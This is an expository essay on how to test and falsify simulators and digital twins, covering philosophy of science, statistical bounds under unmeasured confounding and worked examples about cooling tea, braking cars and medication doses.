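If a thermometer in the real tea reads 46 degrees, someone who ran the program with ten-minute steps might reject the law of cooling, although the error comes only from the length of the steps. With 50-minute steps, the program would calculate that the tea cools to −85 degrees in the first step and heats up to 177.5 degrees in the next.

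In 1955, the meteorologist Norman Phillips simulated the circulation of the whole atmosphere. *Validation of Simulation* (Küppers and Lenhard, 2005) reports that his model reproduced the main wind patterns but broke down into chaos after about four simulated weeks. Phillips blamed discretisation errors rather than the physics.

An assessor can investigate both possible causes without observing the real process. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, distinguishes searching the code for mistakes from estimating the numerical error of its solutions. Modellers can compare the output with an exact solution where one exists, or with the output of an independently written program. In the tea example, halving the ten-minute step and rerunning the program would change the answer by more than four degrees, which is reason enough to distrust it. We learn nothing about a real aquifer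 from such checks, as Oreskes and colleagues rightly argued, but the checks leave fewer possible causes to consider when a later prediction fails.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that in practice modellers cannot separate these checks from the comparison with the world. In his account of climate modelling, which Pronskikh sets out, modellers compare the program's output with data. If the two disagree, they change either the equations or the way the program solves them, and repeat this until they accept the result. By then nobody can tell whether the match is due to the equations or to the way the program solves them.

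In the tea example, a modeller who keeps the ten-minute steps can make the program give the right temperature after 20 minutes by lowering the cooling constant from 0.05 to 0.0393. The error in the constant then cancels the error from the steps. If a colleague uses the new constant in a program with 12-second steps, that program will predict 51.8 degrees after 20 minutes, which is six degrees too hot.

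Pronskikh's remedy is to build complex simulators in levels. Modellers start with a basic process, such as a single cloud. They check the code and its numerical accuracy, then compare the cloud model with data about clouds. Next they embed the cloud model in a model of a weather front, check that model in the same way, and compare it with separate data about fronts. If it disagrees with those data, they may adjust the front model but not the cloud model inside it, even if changing the cloud model would improve the fit. Pronskikh concedes that this is not always feasible and may not produce the best fit to every data set, but he expects the resulting simulator to perform better outside the range of the data.

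Someone who understands the hardware could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but Durán and Formanek (2018) point out in *Grounds for trust* that nobody could do this for most scientific simulations. They think people can still have good reason to trust such a simulation, and name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

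The remedy is harder to apply to the eventual cure for Phillips's instability. Akio Arakawa rewrote part of the calculation so that it preserved kinetic energy, although friction in the real atmosphere turns some of that energy into heat. His model stayed stable, and in a 1978 comparison of three models it was the only one with the irregular behaviour typical of the real atmosphere outside the tropics. Küppers and Lenhard conclude that modellers can't justify a simulation by the physics behind it and have to judge it by its results. Pronskikh replies that modellers can still check whether a program carries out an equation correctly, even if the equation is physically unrealistic. That is true, but passing this check would only rule out a programming error. It would leave open whether the unrealistic equation represents the atmosphere well.

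Pronskikh also recommends simulating the same system with two or more different models. Agreement between them supports only the parts in which they differ. He mentions two programs for simulating particle beams, MAD and Synergia, which make quite different high-level assumptions but share a theory of electromagnetism. Their agreement would be no evidence against a mistake in how both apply that theory.

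### If every model is false

Refuting a model can also seem too easy, because every model leaves something out. The law of cooling ignores evaporation, and no real die is perfectly fair. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, quotes the ecologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that such omissions make all models "both true and false". If so, an assessor who tests whether a model is exactly right already knows that it isn't, and a failed test shows only that they collected enough data. Even the die simulator that was good enough for the game designer would fail after enough throws.

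The usual reply is to test whether the model is good enough for its intended use. Like Sargent, Rykiel ties validation to that use, and he wants the builders to state their criteria before the test. For the tea, H might be that the program predicts the temperature after 20 minutes to within 2 degrees, for this kind of mug in this kitchen. (Statisticians call such a limit an equivalence margin.) A model that is false in many respects can still satisfy H, and if it does not, its users need to know. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that evidence bears on hypotheses about a model's "adequacy for purpose", not on the model as such.

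A model can therefore pass for one purpose and fail for another. According to Rykiel, the ecologist Hal Caswell suggested that people might validate a model as a predictor but refute it as a scientific theory. The tea program with ten-minute steps and the wrong cooling constant is such a model. It gives the right temperature after 20 minutes, but anyone who used it to learn how fast tea loses heat would get the wrong answer.

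Testing for adequacy also makes Duhem's problem less pressing. People who use a simulator rely on its equations, code and usual input data together. If the combination misses its target, it is inadequate whichever part is at fault, provided the measurements of the real process are sound. The assessor has to find the faulty part only when someone wants to repair the simulator or reuse one of its parts elsewhere.

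Rykiel says that a model must be validated again when its context changes, and that a model that fails in a new setting remains useful where it has already passed. Critics might see this as the kind of escape Popper wanted to forbid, since defenders of a failed model can always narrow its purpose until it passes. Rykiel's rule is reasonable if they announce the smaller claim openly and that claim is enough for the model's users. But he finds that the most common problem with ecological and environmental models is that nobody states the validation criteria, so no result can count as a failure.

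No formula determines which criteria are right. Kleindorfer, O'Neill and Ganeshan (1998), in *Validation in Simulation*, survey the philosophical positions behind modellers' methods and find that they range from objectivist to relativist. Roughly, objectivists hold that standards of validity are independent of who applies them, and relativists hold that the standards depend on a community's framework. Kleindorfer et al. favour a view in between. They hold that no algorithm can validate a model, but that some arguments for a model are better than others, and that the modeller has an ethical duty to argue responsibly. Saam, in *Understanding Simulation Validation*, finds this perspective "rather fruitless". It does give the assessor little practical help, but it fits Duhem's problem, because logic alone does not determine which assumption to give up, and the assessor has to give reasons for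 his choice.

### What a pass is worth

Even a modest claim of adequacy covers occasions that nobody has observed yet. If the tea program was within 2 degrees on twenty evenings, it could still be wrong on the twenty-first. Popper calls a theory "corroborated" when it has withstood detailed and severe tests and no better theory has replaced it. He insists that corroboration does not make the theory true, or even probable. He argues that justifying a probability would require a principle for reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and that this principle would itself need a justification. He would rather we ask what tests a hypothesis has withstood than how probable it is.

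On this view, it matters a great deal which tests the model has passed. Popper recommends testing predictions that do not follow from the currently accepted theory, especially ones that contradict it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed a related idea she calls severity. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. A pass therefore counts for more when the test was more likely to expose a flaw.

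A test can be severe for one flaw and worthless for another. In the example of the 600 die throws, the simulator passes if the record contains between 60 and 140 sixes. If the real die landed on six a quarter of the time, the record would fall outside those limits about four times in five, so a pass is fairly good evidence against that flaw. But a pass is no evidence against a die that favours threes over fours, because the test counts only sixes.

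Bayes' rule puts numbers on this, for anyone willing to start with a probability. (Popper would not be, and Mayo's account does without such starting points.) Suppose that a simulator has a particular flaw with probability 0.5, that the test exposes the flaw with probability d if it is there, and that the test never fails a simulator without it. There are two ways to pass. A flawed simulator slips through with probability 0.5(1 − d), and a flawless one passes with probability 0.5. After a pass,

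> probability of the flaw = 0.5(1 − d) / [0.5(1 − d) + 0.5] = (1 − d)/(2 − d)

If a simulator has a 0.5 chance of having a flaw, passing a test that detects the flaw only 10 per cent of the time lowers that probability to 0.47, so the assessor learns almost nothing. Passing a test that detects it 95 per cent of the time lowers the probability to 0.05. The result also depends on how likely the flaw was before the test. If a hastily written simulator has a 0.9 chance of having the flaw, the probability is still 0.31 after it passes the 95 per cent test.

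Many weak tests can add up to a strong one. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing a simulator's flaw, the flawed simulator will pass 29 in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. Repeated head readings in the aquifer example do not add up this way because they are not independent: a flaw that one reading cannot reveal will not show up in the others either.

Finding d is the difficult part. One approach is to plant known faults in copies of the simulator and count how many the test catches. This may overestimate d, because people tend to plant the kinds of fault they have already thought of. Duhem's problem also affects passed tests, since a wrong input can hide a flaw as well as imitate one, as the pumping forecast did in the Blue River Basin.

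### The rule of three

When a flaw appears only occasionally, it is useful to know how often. Suppose a clinic uses a simulator to predict how long each patient will wait, and counts a prediction as a failure if it is wrong by more than 15 minutes. If an assessor checks the predictions for n patients and finds no failures, the failure rate may still be above zero, but there is a limit to how high it can plausibly be.

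If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor looks for the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

> p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an assessor who runs 300 trials without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent. If the true rate were above 1 per cent, 300 trials would all succeed less than 5 per cent of the time, but it does not follow that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 1 per cent.

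The bound falls slowly, and lowering it to one failure in a million would take about three million clean trials. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. If the programmers then fixed the fault, the new version would need 300 clean trials of its own. The assessor could not just delete the failure from the record, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

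All of this assumes that the trials are independent random draws from the conditions in which people will use the simulator. An assessor who searches for failures by optimisation may find them much sooner, but if she finds none, the rule of three does not apply, because she did not choose the trials at random.

Test cases can easily depend on one another. Suppose the 300 patients came on ten days, thirty on each, and the simulator's predictions fail for a whole day whenever a doctor is off sick. The assessor then has only ten independent trials, so the rule of three gives a bound of 30 per cent on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 26 per cent.

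The sample can also miss part of the intended use. Suppose the assessor drew her 300 patients at random, but only from ordinary weeks, and 2 per cent of the clinic's patients come during flu epidemics. Her bound of 1 per cent holds for the ordinary weeks. The simulator might be wrong about every epidemic patient, so the bound for all patients is about 3 per cent. Checking more patients from ordinary weeks could not bring it below 2 per cent, but checking patients from an epidemic might.

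## Why observational records cannot certify a simulator of interventions

To check the clinic's simulator, the assessor compared each predicted wait with the patient's real one. Many simulators are also used to predict outcomes that cannot be checked this way, such as how a patient would have fared on a drug that her doctor decided against. Hospital records and driving logs are *observational* data, which means they contain what people chose to do and what happened next. Even unlimited data of this kind cannot certify a simulator that predicts the results of other choices, unless the assessor adds assumptions.

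### Potential outcomes

In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins introduce the subject with a table about Zeus's extended family. For each of the 20 members, the table lists whether they would die with a heart transplant and whether they would die without one. These are the member's *potential outcomes*. Zeus would die with the transplant and survive without it, the reverse is true of Kronos, and Hera would survive either way. Ten members would die if everyone had the transplant, and ten would also die if nobody did, because the transplant would kill six members and save six others.

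Nobody could fill in such a table for real patients. If Zeus has the transplant, his doctors never learn what would have happened without it. Let A be the action taken and Y(a) the outcome that would follow from action a. A record contains the starting state, A and Y(A), but not the potential outcomes of the other actions.

Cornish and colleagues use potential outcomes to define interventional correctness. When a process has several steps, each sequence of actions has its own potential history. A simulator is interventionally correct if, for practically every starting state that occurs and every sequence of actions, its simulated histories have the same distribution as the real histories that would follow those actions. A planner can run such a simulator many times under each plan and pick the plan with the best results. This also works when a plan responds to events, such as by raising a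 dose if the patient's blood pressure falls.

A simulator can be interventionally correct without predicting what happens to any one individual. Suppose a simulator of Zeus's family receives no information that distinguishes one member from another. It is interventionally correct if it "kills" a patient with probability one half, with or without the transplant. It would help someone estimate the number of deaths, but it would not help Zeus, who needs to know whether he would be one of them.

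A simulator can also match the records without correctly predicting the effects of interventions. The people in the records had reasons for acting as they did, and those reasons may be related to the outcome.

### The cars with old brake pads

Cornish and colleagues illustrate this with an assessor who wants to check a simulator of a particular make of car against driving records from a fleet. Braking hard stops a car with fairly new brake pads, but it sends a car with old pads into a skid. The drivers know roughly how old their pads are, and those with old pads tend not to brake hard. The records do not include the age of the pads.

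Suppose the fleet has 1,000 cars, and each driver once had to stop for an obstacle. The drivers with new brake pads all braked hard, and those with old pads all braked gently.

| | Cars | What the driver did | Cars that would stop in time if braked hard | Do the records contain this outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pads | 700 | Braked hard | 630 (90%) | Yes |
| Old pads | 300 | Braked gently | 30 (10%) | No |
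| Whole fleet | 1,000 | | 660 (66%) | Only for 700 cars |

In the records, 630 of the 700 cars whose drivers braked hard stopped in time, a share of 0.90. If every driver had braked hard, the share would have been 0.66. Suppose one simulator, Sim-90, predicts that a car from this fleet will stop in time with probability 0.90 if the driver brakes hard, and another, Sim-66, predicts 0.66. Sim-66 is correct, and an engineer who relied on Sim-90 to design an automatic braking system would be badly misled.

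An assessor who compares both simulators directly with the records will reach the opposite conclusion. Sim-90 matches the records perfectly. If the assessor treats the 700 cars as a random sample of the fleet, Sim-66 predicts about 462 stops, with a standard deviation of about 12.5, so the recorded 630 is more than 13 standard deviations too high. More records of the same kind would make the assessor more confident in the wrong answer.

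The attempted falsification of Sim-66 relies on a false conditional, that if the simulator were correct, it would match the hard-braking records. A correct simulator would match them only if the cars in those records were like the rest of the fleet. As in Duhem's examples, the prediction failed because an auxiliary hypothesis was false, though here the assessor may not have noticed that she was using one.

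The age of the brake pads influenced both what the drivers did and whether hard braking would work, but nobody recorded it. Statisticians call this *unmeasured confounding*. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives a medical example. A drug makes patients gain weight only if they have a certain enzyme, and doctors prescribe it only to patients whose laboratory results show the enzyme. If those results are missing from the data, the drug appears to cause weight gain in everyone who takes it, but it would have no effect on patients who lack the enzyme.

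### One set of records, several possible fleets

The assessor might hope that a cleverer analysis of the same records would favour Sim-66. It can't, because the records contain no case of hard braking with old pads. The 10 per cent in the example could be any other figure, and every record would stay as it is:

| Old-pad cars that would stop if braked hard | Recorded stops after hard braking | Share of the whole fleet that would stop | Correct simulator |
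|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 630 of 700 | 0.66 | Sim-66 |
| 50% | 630 of 700 | 0.78 | Neither |
| 90% | 630 of 700 | 0.90 | Sim-90 |

Cornish and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever people sometimes take a different action from the one in question. Their theorem covers sequences of actions, but a single action is enough to show how the proof works.

Let p be the probability that someone takes action a, and suppose that p is less than 1. For any outcome y,

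> P(Y(a) = y) = p × P(Y(a) = y | A = a) + (1 − p) × P(Y(a) = y | A ≠ a)

The records give p and the probability that p multiplies, but not the last probability, which concerns what would have happened under a in the cases where people did something else.

We can construct a second process in which a always produces the outcome y\* in those cases, where y\* is an outcome that a was not certain to produce there in the real process. Everything else stays the same, including the outcome of a where people took it and the outcomes of all other actions.

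When someone took a, the record still contains the old outcome of a. When they took another action, the record contains that action's outcome, which has not changed either, so the two processes produce exactly the same records. But if q is the old probability of y\* in the altered cases, the overall probability that a leads to y\* has gone up by (1 − p)(1 − q), which is more than zero. The records therefore do not determine the interventional distribution.

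In the car example, let y\* be stopping in time. Then p is 0.7 and q is 0.1, and the share of the fleet that would stop in time rises by 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, from 0.66 to 0.93.

People who work on causal inference have known this result for decades, often under the name "the fundamental problem of causal inference", though Cornish and colleagues think it is less familiar to people who build digital twins. Nor does it depend on an unlucky choice of example. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* is one of several works that cite a 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues,

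 which that 2026 paper summarises as follows: for almost all causal models, observational data do not settle what interventions would do. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, go further and observe that, without assumptions, observational data never determine the results of every possible intervention.

### Why no hypothesis can get around this

The theorem is about distributions, and an assessor might still hope that the records could establish some cleverly chosen hypothesis H that guarantees correctness.

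Suppose an assessor could use observational records to establish a hypothesis H, which implies that the simulator has the right distribution for every action. If people have at least two actions to choose from, there is at least one they do not always take. By the theorem, there is a second process with the same records but a different distribution for that action. The simulator is wrong about the second process, so H is false of it. But an assessor of the second process would have the same records and would conclude that H was true. Any procedure that certifies the simulator from these records for the first process would therefore also certify it for the second, where it is wrong.

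The argument holds for any amount of data, because the two processes would produce the same records forever. It also holds for any H that implies that the simulator is correct.

Accepting a small risk of error doesn't help much. Under Ibeling and Icard's lenient definition, a hypothesis is statistically verifiable if there is a series of tests, on more and more data, that wrongly accept it no more often than some fixed rate and become practically certain to accept it when it is true. No H that implies interventional correctness can meet this standard with observational records alone. Any test accepts H equally often for both processes, so it can't accept H almost always for one and rarely for the other.

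Every correct simulator has an incorrect counterpart that the records can't distinguish from it, so a test that limits the user's risk to 5 per cent, as in the waiting-room example, can certify a correct simulator at most 5 per cent of the time. In that example, only borderline correct simulators were this hard to certify.

The two aquifer models with the same water levels posed a similar problem, but in that case the modeller could gauge the river. Once a driver has braked gently, no instrument can measure how the car would have stopped if the driver had braked hard. The assessor needs either a different kind of data or a reason to think that evidence from other cars applies to this one.

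### Assuming that nothing important is missing

People usually justify using observational records to judge a simulator of interventions by assuming *no unmeasured confounding*. This assumption holds if people chose each action using only recorded information, plus perhaps chance unrelated to the process, such as a coin toss. The cases where people took the action are then a fair sample of all cases with the same recorded information.

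This still isn't enough for the fleet. Suppose the records also include the age of the pads, and nothing else confounds them. The assessor knows that 300 cars had old pads, but she has still never seen one of them brake hard. The missing condition is *positivity*, which requires that every kind of case had some chance of each action. A course handout from UC Davis lists it alongside no unmeasured confounding and consistency (the link between recorded and potential outcomes).

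If a tenth of the drivers with old pads had braked hard, the records would contain 30 such cars, of which about 3 would have stopped. The raw share of hard-braking cars that stopped would be 633 out of 730, or 0.87, which is still far too high. But the assessor could work out the share separately for new and old pads and weight each by the fraction of the fleet with those pads, which gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. She could then certify Sim-66 to within the sampling error.

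*Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026), a simulation study of weight-loss treatment, compares four digital twins that fitted the same data but disagreed about a treatment strategy by more than a percentage point of weight loss. Where patients had followed the strategy, a statistical correction brought the four estimates to within a few hundredths of a point of each other and of the true value. For patients the data did not cover, an extrapolation that used no knowledge of the biology was off by half a point, with nothing to indicate the error. The method has not yet been tested on clinical data. A likely problem there, according to the paper, is that patients may stop treatment because of its cost or their insurance, and the records may not include those reasons.

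The assumption of no unmeasured confounding matters even more when a simulator replaces a control group. In a single-arm trial every patient gets the new treatment, and *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (2026) recommends comparing them with simulated patients under standard care. If the assumption holds, the difference in outcomes is due to the treatment. But if the volunteers are healthier than the historical patients in some unrecorded way, the comparison will overstate the treatment's benefit.

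The assessor can't use the records to check whether the assumption is true. In the fleet where 90 per cent of old-pad cars would stop, the age of the pads makes no difference to hard braking, so it isn't a confounder. In the fleet where 10 per cent would stop, it is a confounder, yet both fleets have the same records. Support for the assumption therefore has to come from knowing how people chose their actions, for instance by asking the drivers.

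Recording more factors makes the assumption more plausible, but it is hard to know when enough have been recorded. Cornish and colleagues point out that the weather might confound the braking records just as the pads do. They think the assumption rarely holds for typical data about processes that involve chance.

### Assigning actions at random

An experimenter can make the assumption true by tossing a coin to decide which drivers brake hard. Then the choice can't be influenced by the age of their pads, the weather or anything else that nobody thought to record. About 70 per cent of the hard-braking cars will have new pads, as in the whole fleet. With 500 cars in that group, about 330 should stop, and the share that stops will have a standard error of about 0.02. That is easily precise enough to tell Sim-66 from Sim-90, but not 0.66 from 0.67.

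Random assignment has its own ways of failing:

- Drivers with old pads may refuse to brake hard when the coin tells them to, which lets the confounding back in.
- One person's action may affect another's outcome. In Hernán and Robins's example, Hera's transplant upsets Zeus so much that he doesn't survive his own. A car that brakes hard can likewise cause trouble for the car behind it, so a trial in which half the drivers brake hard may not show what would happen if they all did.
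- "Braking hard" may cover several different actions, as a transplant by a skilled surgeon differs from one by a clumsy surgeon. The result of the trial then applies only to the mixture of versions that it used.

Many trials are also too expensive or dangerous to run. Interventional correctness covers every sequence of actions, and even a large trial would have few patients for each. If doctors choose among five doses in each of four hours, there are 625 sequences, so a trial with 10,000 patients would have only 16 for each sequence.

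Even a perfect trial measures a process only as it was during the trial. If half the fleet has old pads by next year, the share of cars that would stop will fall to 0.50, and Sim-66 will no longer be correct. Cornish and colleagues note that their falsification method has the same limitation.

### Recording everything that matters

Confounding also disappears if the process is deterministic and the records contain its full state, because the recorded history and the chosen action then determine the outcome. A driver may still have private reasons for braking gently, but among cars with the same recorded state, those reasons can't be correlated with how the car would respond, because those cars would all respond to the same braking in the same way. Cornish and colleagues think this assumption may be reasonable in some low-level physics and engineering problems.

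Positivity is still a problem, since someone must have tried the action in each relevant state or know the law that governs the response. A full record of the state is also a demanding requirement. If two cars with the same recorded state brake equally hard and only one stops, either the records are missing something or the process is not deterministic. Such a pair would refute the assumption that the record is full and the process deterministic, but finding no such pair doesn't establish it. Suppose new pads always stop the car, old pads never do, and drivers with old pads never brake hard. Every recorded case of hard braking then ends in a stop, so the process looks deterministic even if the records omit the pads. Yet if every car braked hard, only the 70 per cent with new pads would stop.

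### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits what people can learn from observational records without further assumptions, but it does not rule out verification by other means. An engineer could inspect the fleet, find that 30 per cent of the cars have old pads, and brake a random sample of those cars hard on a test track. If the track is enough like the road, the test supplies the outcomes that the records lack. Cornish and colleagues recommend combining data analysis with other evidence, such as expert knowledge and inspection of the simulator's code.

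The records can also show that some simulators are wrong, without any assumption about confounding. Of the 1,000 cars, 70 braked hard and failed to stop, so even if every car with old pads would have stopped, the share of the fleet that would stop after braking hard could not exceed 93 per cent. A simulator that predicts 97 per cent must therefore be wrong.

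## Falsifying a simulator with worst-case bounds

The argument against the simulator that predicts 97 per cent works for any action whose outcome has a lowest and highest possible value. The econometrician Charles Manski published the general form in 1990. Cornish and colleagues extended it to sequences of actions, used it to build a statistical test, and tried the test on a simulator of human physiology.

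### Manski's bounds

Again let p be the share of cases in which people took action a. The average outcome of a splits in the same way as the probability of an outcome did:

> average of Y(a) = p × (average where people took a) + (1 − p) × (average of Y(a) where they did not)

The records don't contain the last average, but it can't be below the lowest possible outcome, y_lo, or above the highest, y_up. Putting those two values in its place gives Manski's bounds:

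> lower bound = p × (average where people took a) + (1 − p) × y_lo
>
> upper bound = p × (average where people took a) + (1 − p) × y_up

Each car in the fleet counts as 1 if it stops in time and 0 if it doesn't. Seventy per cent of the drivers braked hard, and 90 per cent of their cars stopped in time. If none of the other 30 per cent of cars would have stopped in time if their drivers had braked hard, the average for hard braking across the fleet is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63. If all of them would have, it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93.

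| Simulator's prediction for hard braking | Between 0.63 and 0.93? | Verdict | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | No | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 0.90 (Sim-90) | Yes | No verdict | Incorrect |
| 0.66 (Sim-66) | Yes | No verdict | Correct |
| 0.60 | No | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Unlike a direct comparison with the records, the bounds do not falsify Sim-66, because they allow for any reason the drivers may have had for braking gently. They also fail to falsify Sim-90, which is wrong, and would still fail however many records of the same kind were added.

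The distance between the bounds is (1 − p) times the range of possible outcomes, so it shrinks as more people take the action. It is 0.3 for hard braking and 0.7 for gentle braking, which only 30 per cent of the drivers chose. When people have only two actions to choose from, these distances always add up to the whole range, so the two actions could always work equally well on average. The bounds alone can therefore never show which of the two is better, although they can refute a simulator that is wrong about one of them.

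Manski advises researchers to start with what the data show under minimal assumptions, which he calls the "domain of consensus", and only then to add stronger assumptions. A simulator that fails at the first stage fails regardless of what anyone believes about the drivers.

### Sequences of actions

Doctors usually treat patients in several steps, and a user may want to know how a simulator performs for a particular group of patients. Suppose a simulator predicts what happens when patients with low blood pressure get one dose of a drug in the first hour and another in the second. An assessor wants to check the simulator for patients whose pressure would still be low after the first dose. The outcome is whether their pressure is normal at the end of the second hour.

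The difficulty is that some patients never got the first dose, so nobody knows whether they belong to this group. Suppose the records cover 1,000 patients:

| Treatment | Pressure after one hour | Patients | In the group? | Outcome of two doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both doses | Still low | 240 | Yes | 180 recovered, 60 did not |
| First dose only | Still low | 60 | Yes | Unknown |
| First dose, with or without a second | Normal | 300 | No | Not relevant |
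| No first dose | Any | 400 | Unknown | Unknown |

For the lower bound, the assessor assumes that all 400 untreated patients belong to the group, and that neither they nor the 60 who missed the second dose would have recovered. That gives 180 recoveries among 700 patients, or 0.257. For the upper bound, the assessor again assumes that all 400 belong to the group, but that they and the 60 would all have recovered. That gives 640 recoveries among 700 patients, or 0.914.

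Counting all 400 as members of the group gives the widest bounds. If only k of them belonged, the lower bound would be 180/(300 + k) and the upper bound would be (240 + k)/(300 + k). The lower bound is smallest and the upper bound largest when k is 400, so the true recovery rate lies between 0.257 and 0.914 however many of the 400 belong.

Cornish and colleagues prove that this works for sequences of any length. For each record, let N be the number of steps, counted from the start, in which the recorded actions match the sequence of interest. The assessor keeps the record if the patient met the conditions for the group up to step N, and ignores what happened later. If the actions matched all the way, she uses the recorded outcome. Otherwise she uses y_lo for the lower bound and y_up for the upper bound. She then averages these values over the kept records to estimate each bound. Everything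 she needs is in the records, so she doesn't have to model the patients or the doctors.

The width follows the same rule as before:

> (upper bound − lower bound) / (y_up − y_lo) = 1 − P(the actions matched throughout, among the records kept)

The bounds use the same recorded outcomes and differ only in the outcomes the assessor had to fill in. In the example, 240 of the 700 patients (0.343) had both doses, so the bounds are 0.657 apart.

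Manski's original bounds can also handle a sequence, by treating it as one big action, but they can't make use of what happened between the steps. Suppose that only 10 of the 300 patients whose pressure was normal after an hour got a second dose anyway. Then 250 of the 1,000 had both doses, and Manski's bounds on the recovery rate for all patients would be 0.75 wide. The bounds for the group are narrower because doctors tend to repeat a dose when the patient still needs it. (They also answer a more specific question.)

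Long sequences are hard to check. If doctors follow the sequence of interest with probability 0.8 at each of four steps, independently, they complete it 41 per cent of the time, and the bounds cover 59 per cent of the range. With a probability of 0.5 at each step, the bounds cover 94 per cent of the range, and hardly any simulator's predictions would fall outside them.

Taufiq presents the same bounds as a contribution to off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one way of choosing actions would work from data collected under another. Unlike the standard methods in that field, the bounds do not require the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

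### Why narrower bounds need assumptions

These bounds are wide, but Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on them in general without assuming more. For any set of records, there is a process that would produce exactly those records and whose true average equals the lower bound, and another whose true average equals the upper bound.

For the driving records, these extremes are a fleet in which none of the cars with old pads would have stopped after hard braking and a fleet in which all of them would have. An assessor who used narrower bounds would therefore reject a simulator that is correct for one of these fleets, and she could not discover the mistake by collecting more records.

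An assessor also can't usefully group patients by an exact value of a continuous observation made after the first action, such as a blood pressure of 82.37 after the first dose. Cornish and colleagues show that the records can't improve on y_lo and y_up for such a group. Practically no treated patient has exactly that pressure, but every untreated patient might have had it if treated, so the untreated could outnumber the treated by any factor. The assessor has to use ranges, such as "below 90", that contain a reasonable share of the treated patients.

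We can get narrower bounds by assuming a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors influenced people's choices. *Sensitivity models* of this kind exist for treatments that continue over several periods, as in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (2023). Cornish and colleagues mention this option but note that the results are less robust, since the assumed limit may be wrong.

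*Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) instead removes the requirement that the outcome have known limits. Without those limits, a few extreme unobserved outcomes could shift the average by any amount, so something else has to restrict them.

### From bounds to a test

So far the 1,000 cars and the 1,000 patients have stood for everybody. In practice they are a sample, so the assessor only has estimates of the bounds. She also has only an estimate of the simulator's average, from a limited number of runs. If the simulator is interventionally correct, its average equals the true one, and two hypotheses follow:

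- The simulator's average is at least the lower bound.
- The simulator's average is at most the upper bound.

Each is an H of the kind that falsification needs, since a correct simulator implies it. Cornish and colleagues test them in five steps.

1. The assessor sets aside a small random part of the records and uses it to choose what to test: a sequence of actions, an outcome and a group. She never uses these records again. If she chose the hypotheses on the same records that she tested them on, she could pick out chance discrepancies and then "discover" them.
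2. She runs the simulator under the chosen actions, from starting states that she draws from the remaining records. She uses each starting state at most once per sequence, which keeps the runs independent of each other.
3. She works out the average outcome in the runs and the average that estimates the bound, and puts a margin of error on each.
4. She rejects the hypothesis if the averages are so far apart that the margins don't overlap.
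5. She corrects for the number of hypotheses that she tested.

If the remaining records contain nobody in the group who followed the whole sequence, or if no simulated patient ends up in the group, she doesn't reject anything.

The margins in the third step come from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values that all lie between y_lo and y_up, the probability that their average exceeds the true mean by more than Δ is at most

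> exp(−2nΔ² / (y_up − y_lo)²)

and the same limit applies to falling short by more than Δ. Setting it equal to α/2 and solving for Δ gives the margin:

> Δ = (y_up − y_lo) × √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

If the hypothesis is true, the assessor can reject it only if at least one of the two margins fails to cover the true value. Each fails with probability at most α/2, so the chance of a wrong rejection is at most α. This bound holds for any sample size and any distribution of outcomes within the range. The main requirement is that the records are independent draws from the same process.

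Many quantities have no natural lowest or highest value, so the assessor imposes limits by *clipping*. In both the real and the simulated outcomes, she replaces any value below a chosen floor with the floor and any value above a chosen ceiling with the ceiling. A correct simulator also gives the right average for the clipped values, so the test stays sound. But the test ignores errors outside the range. For example, if real patients' values tend to be just above the ceiling and simulated patients' values far above it, clipping makes them look the same.

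The last step needs a correction because an assessor who tests 1,442 true hypotheses at the 5 per cent level could expect up to 72 wrong rejections. Holm's method sorts the results by *p-value*, the smallest α at which the assessor would reject a hypothesis. With m hypotheses, she compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, rejecting each hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The chance of even one wrong rejection is then at most 5 per cent, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. With 1,442 hypotheses, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.000035 for her to reject any of them.

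### The cost in data

A guarantee that holds for every distribution requires a lot of data. Take the simulator that predicts 0.95 for the fleet, where the true upper bound is 0.93. The gap is 0.02, so each margin has to shrink to about 0.01. At the 5 per cent level, for a single hypothesis, that takes

> n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,444

records, and as many simulator runs. Even then the assessor has only about an even chance of rejecting the simulator, because the observed gap will be smaller than 0.02 about half the time. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take about 26,700 of each. If this were the first of 1,442 hypotheses in Holm's order, even odds would take about 55,000 of each.

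With the original 1,000 cars and 1,000 runs, each margin is 0.043, so an assessor could not reject even a simulator in which hard braking always stops the car. Her lower limit for the simulator would be 0.957, which is below her upper limit of 0.973 for the upper bound.

Most of this data requirement comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which must hold even for outcomes split evenly between the two extremes, where averages vary the most. Outcomes that are "yes" 93 per cent of the time vary much less. A standard large-sample test of the same single hypothesis would have an even chance of rejecting it with about 760 records and 760 runs. Its error rate would only be approximate, but the approximation is usually good for yes-or-no outcomes in samples of that size.

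The assessor also needs fewer records if she can run the simulator often enough to know its average almost exactly. The margin of error on the records can then be as wide as the whole gap, and about 4,600 records are enough with Hoeffding's inequality.

### The Pulse study

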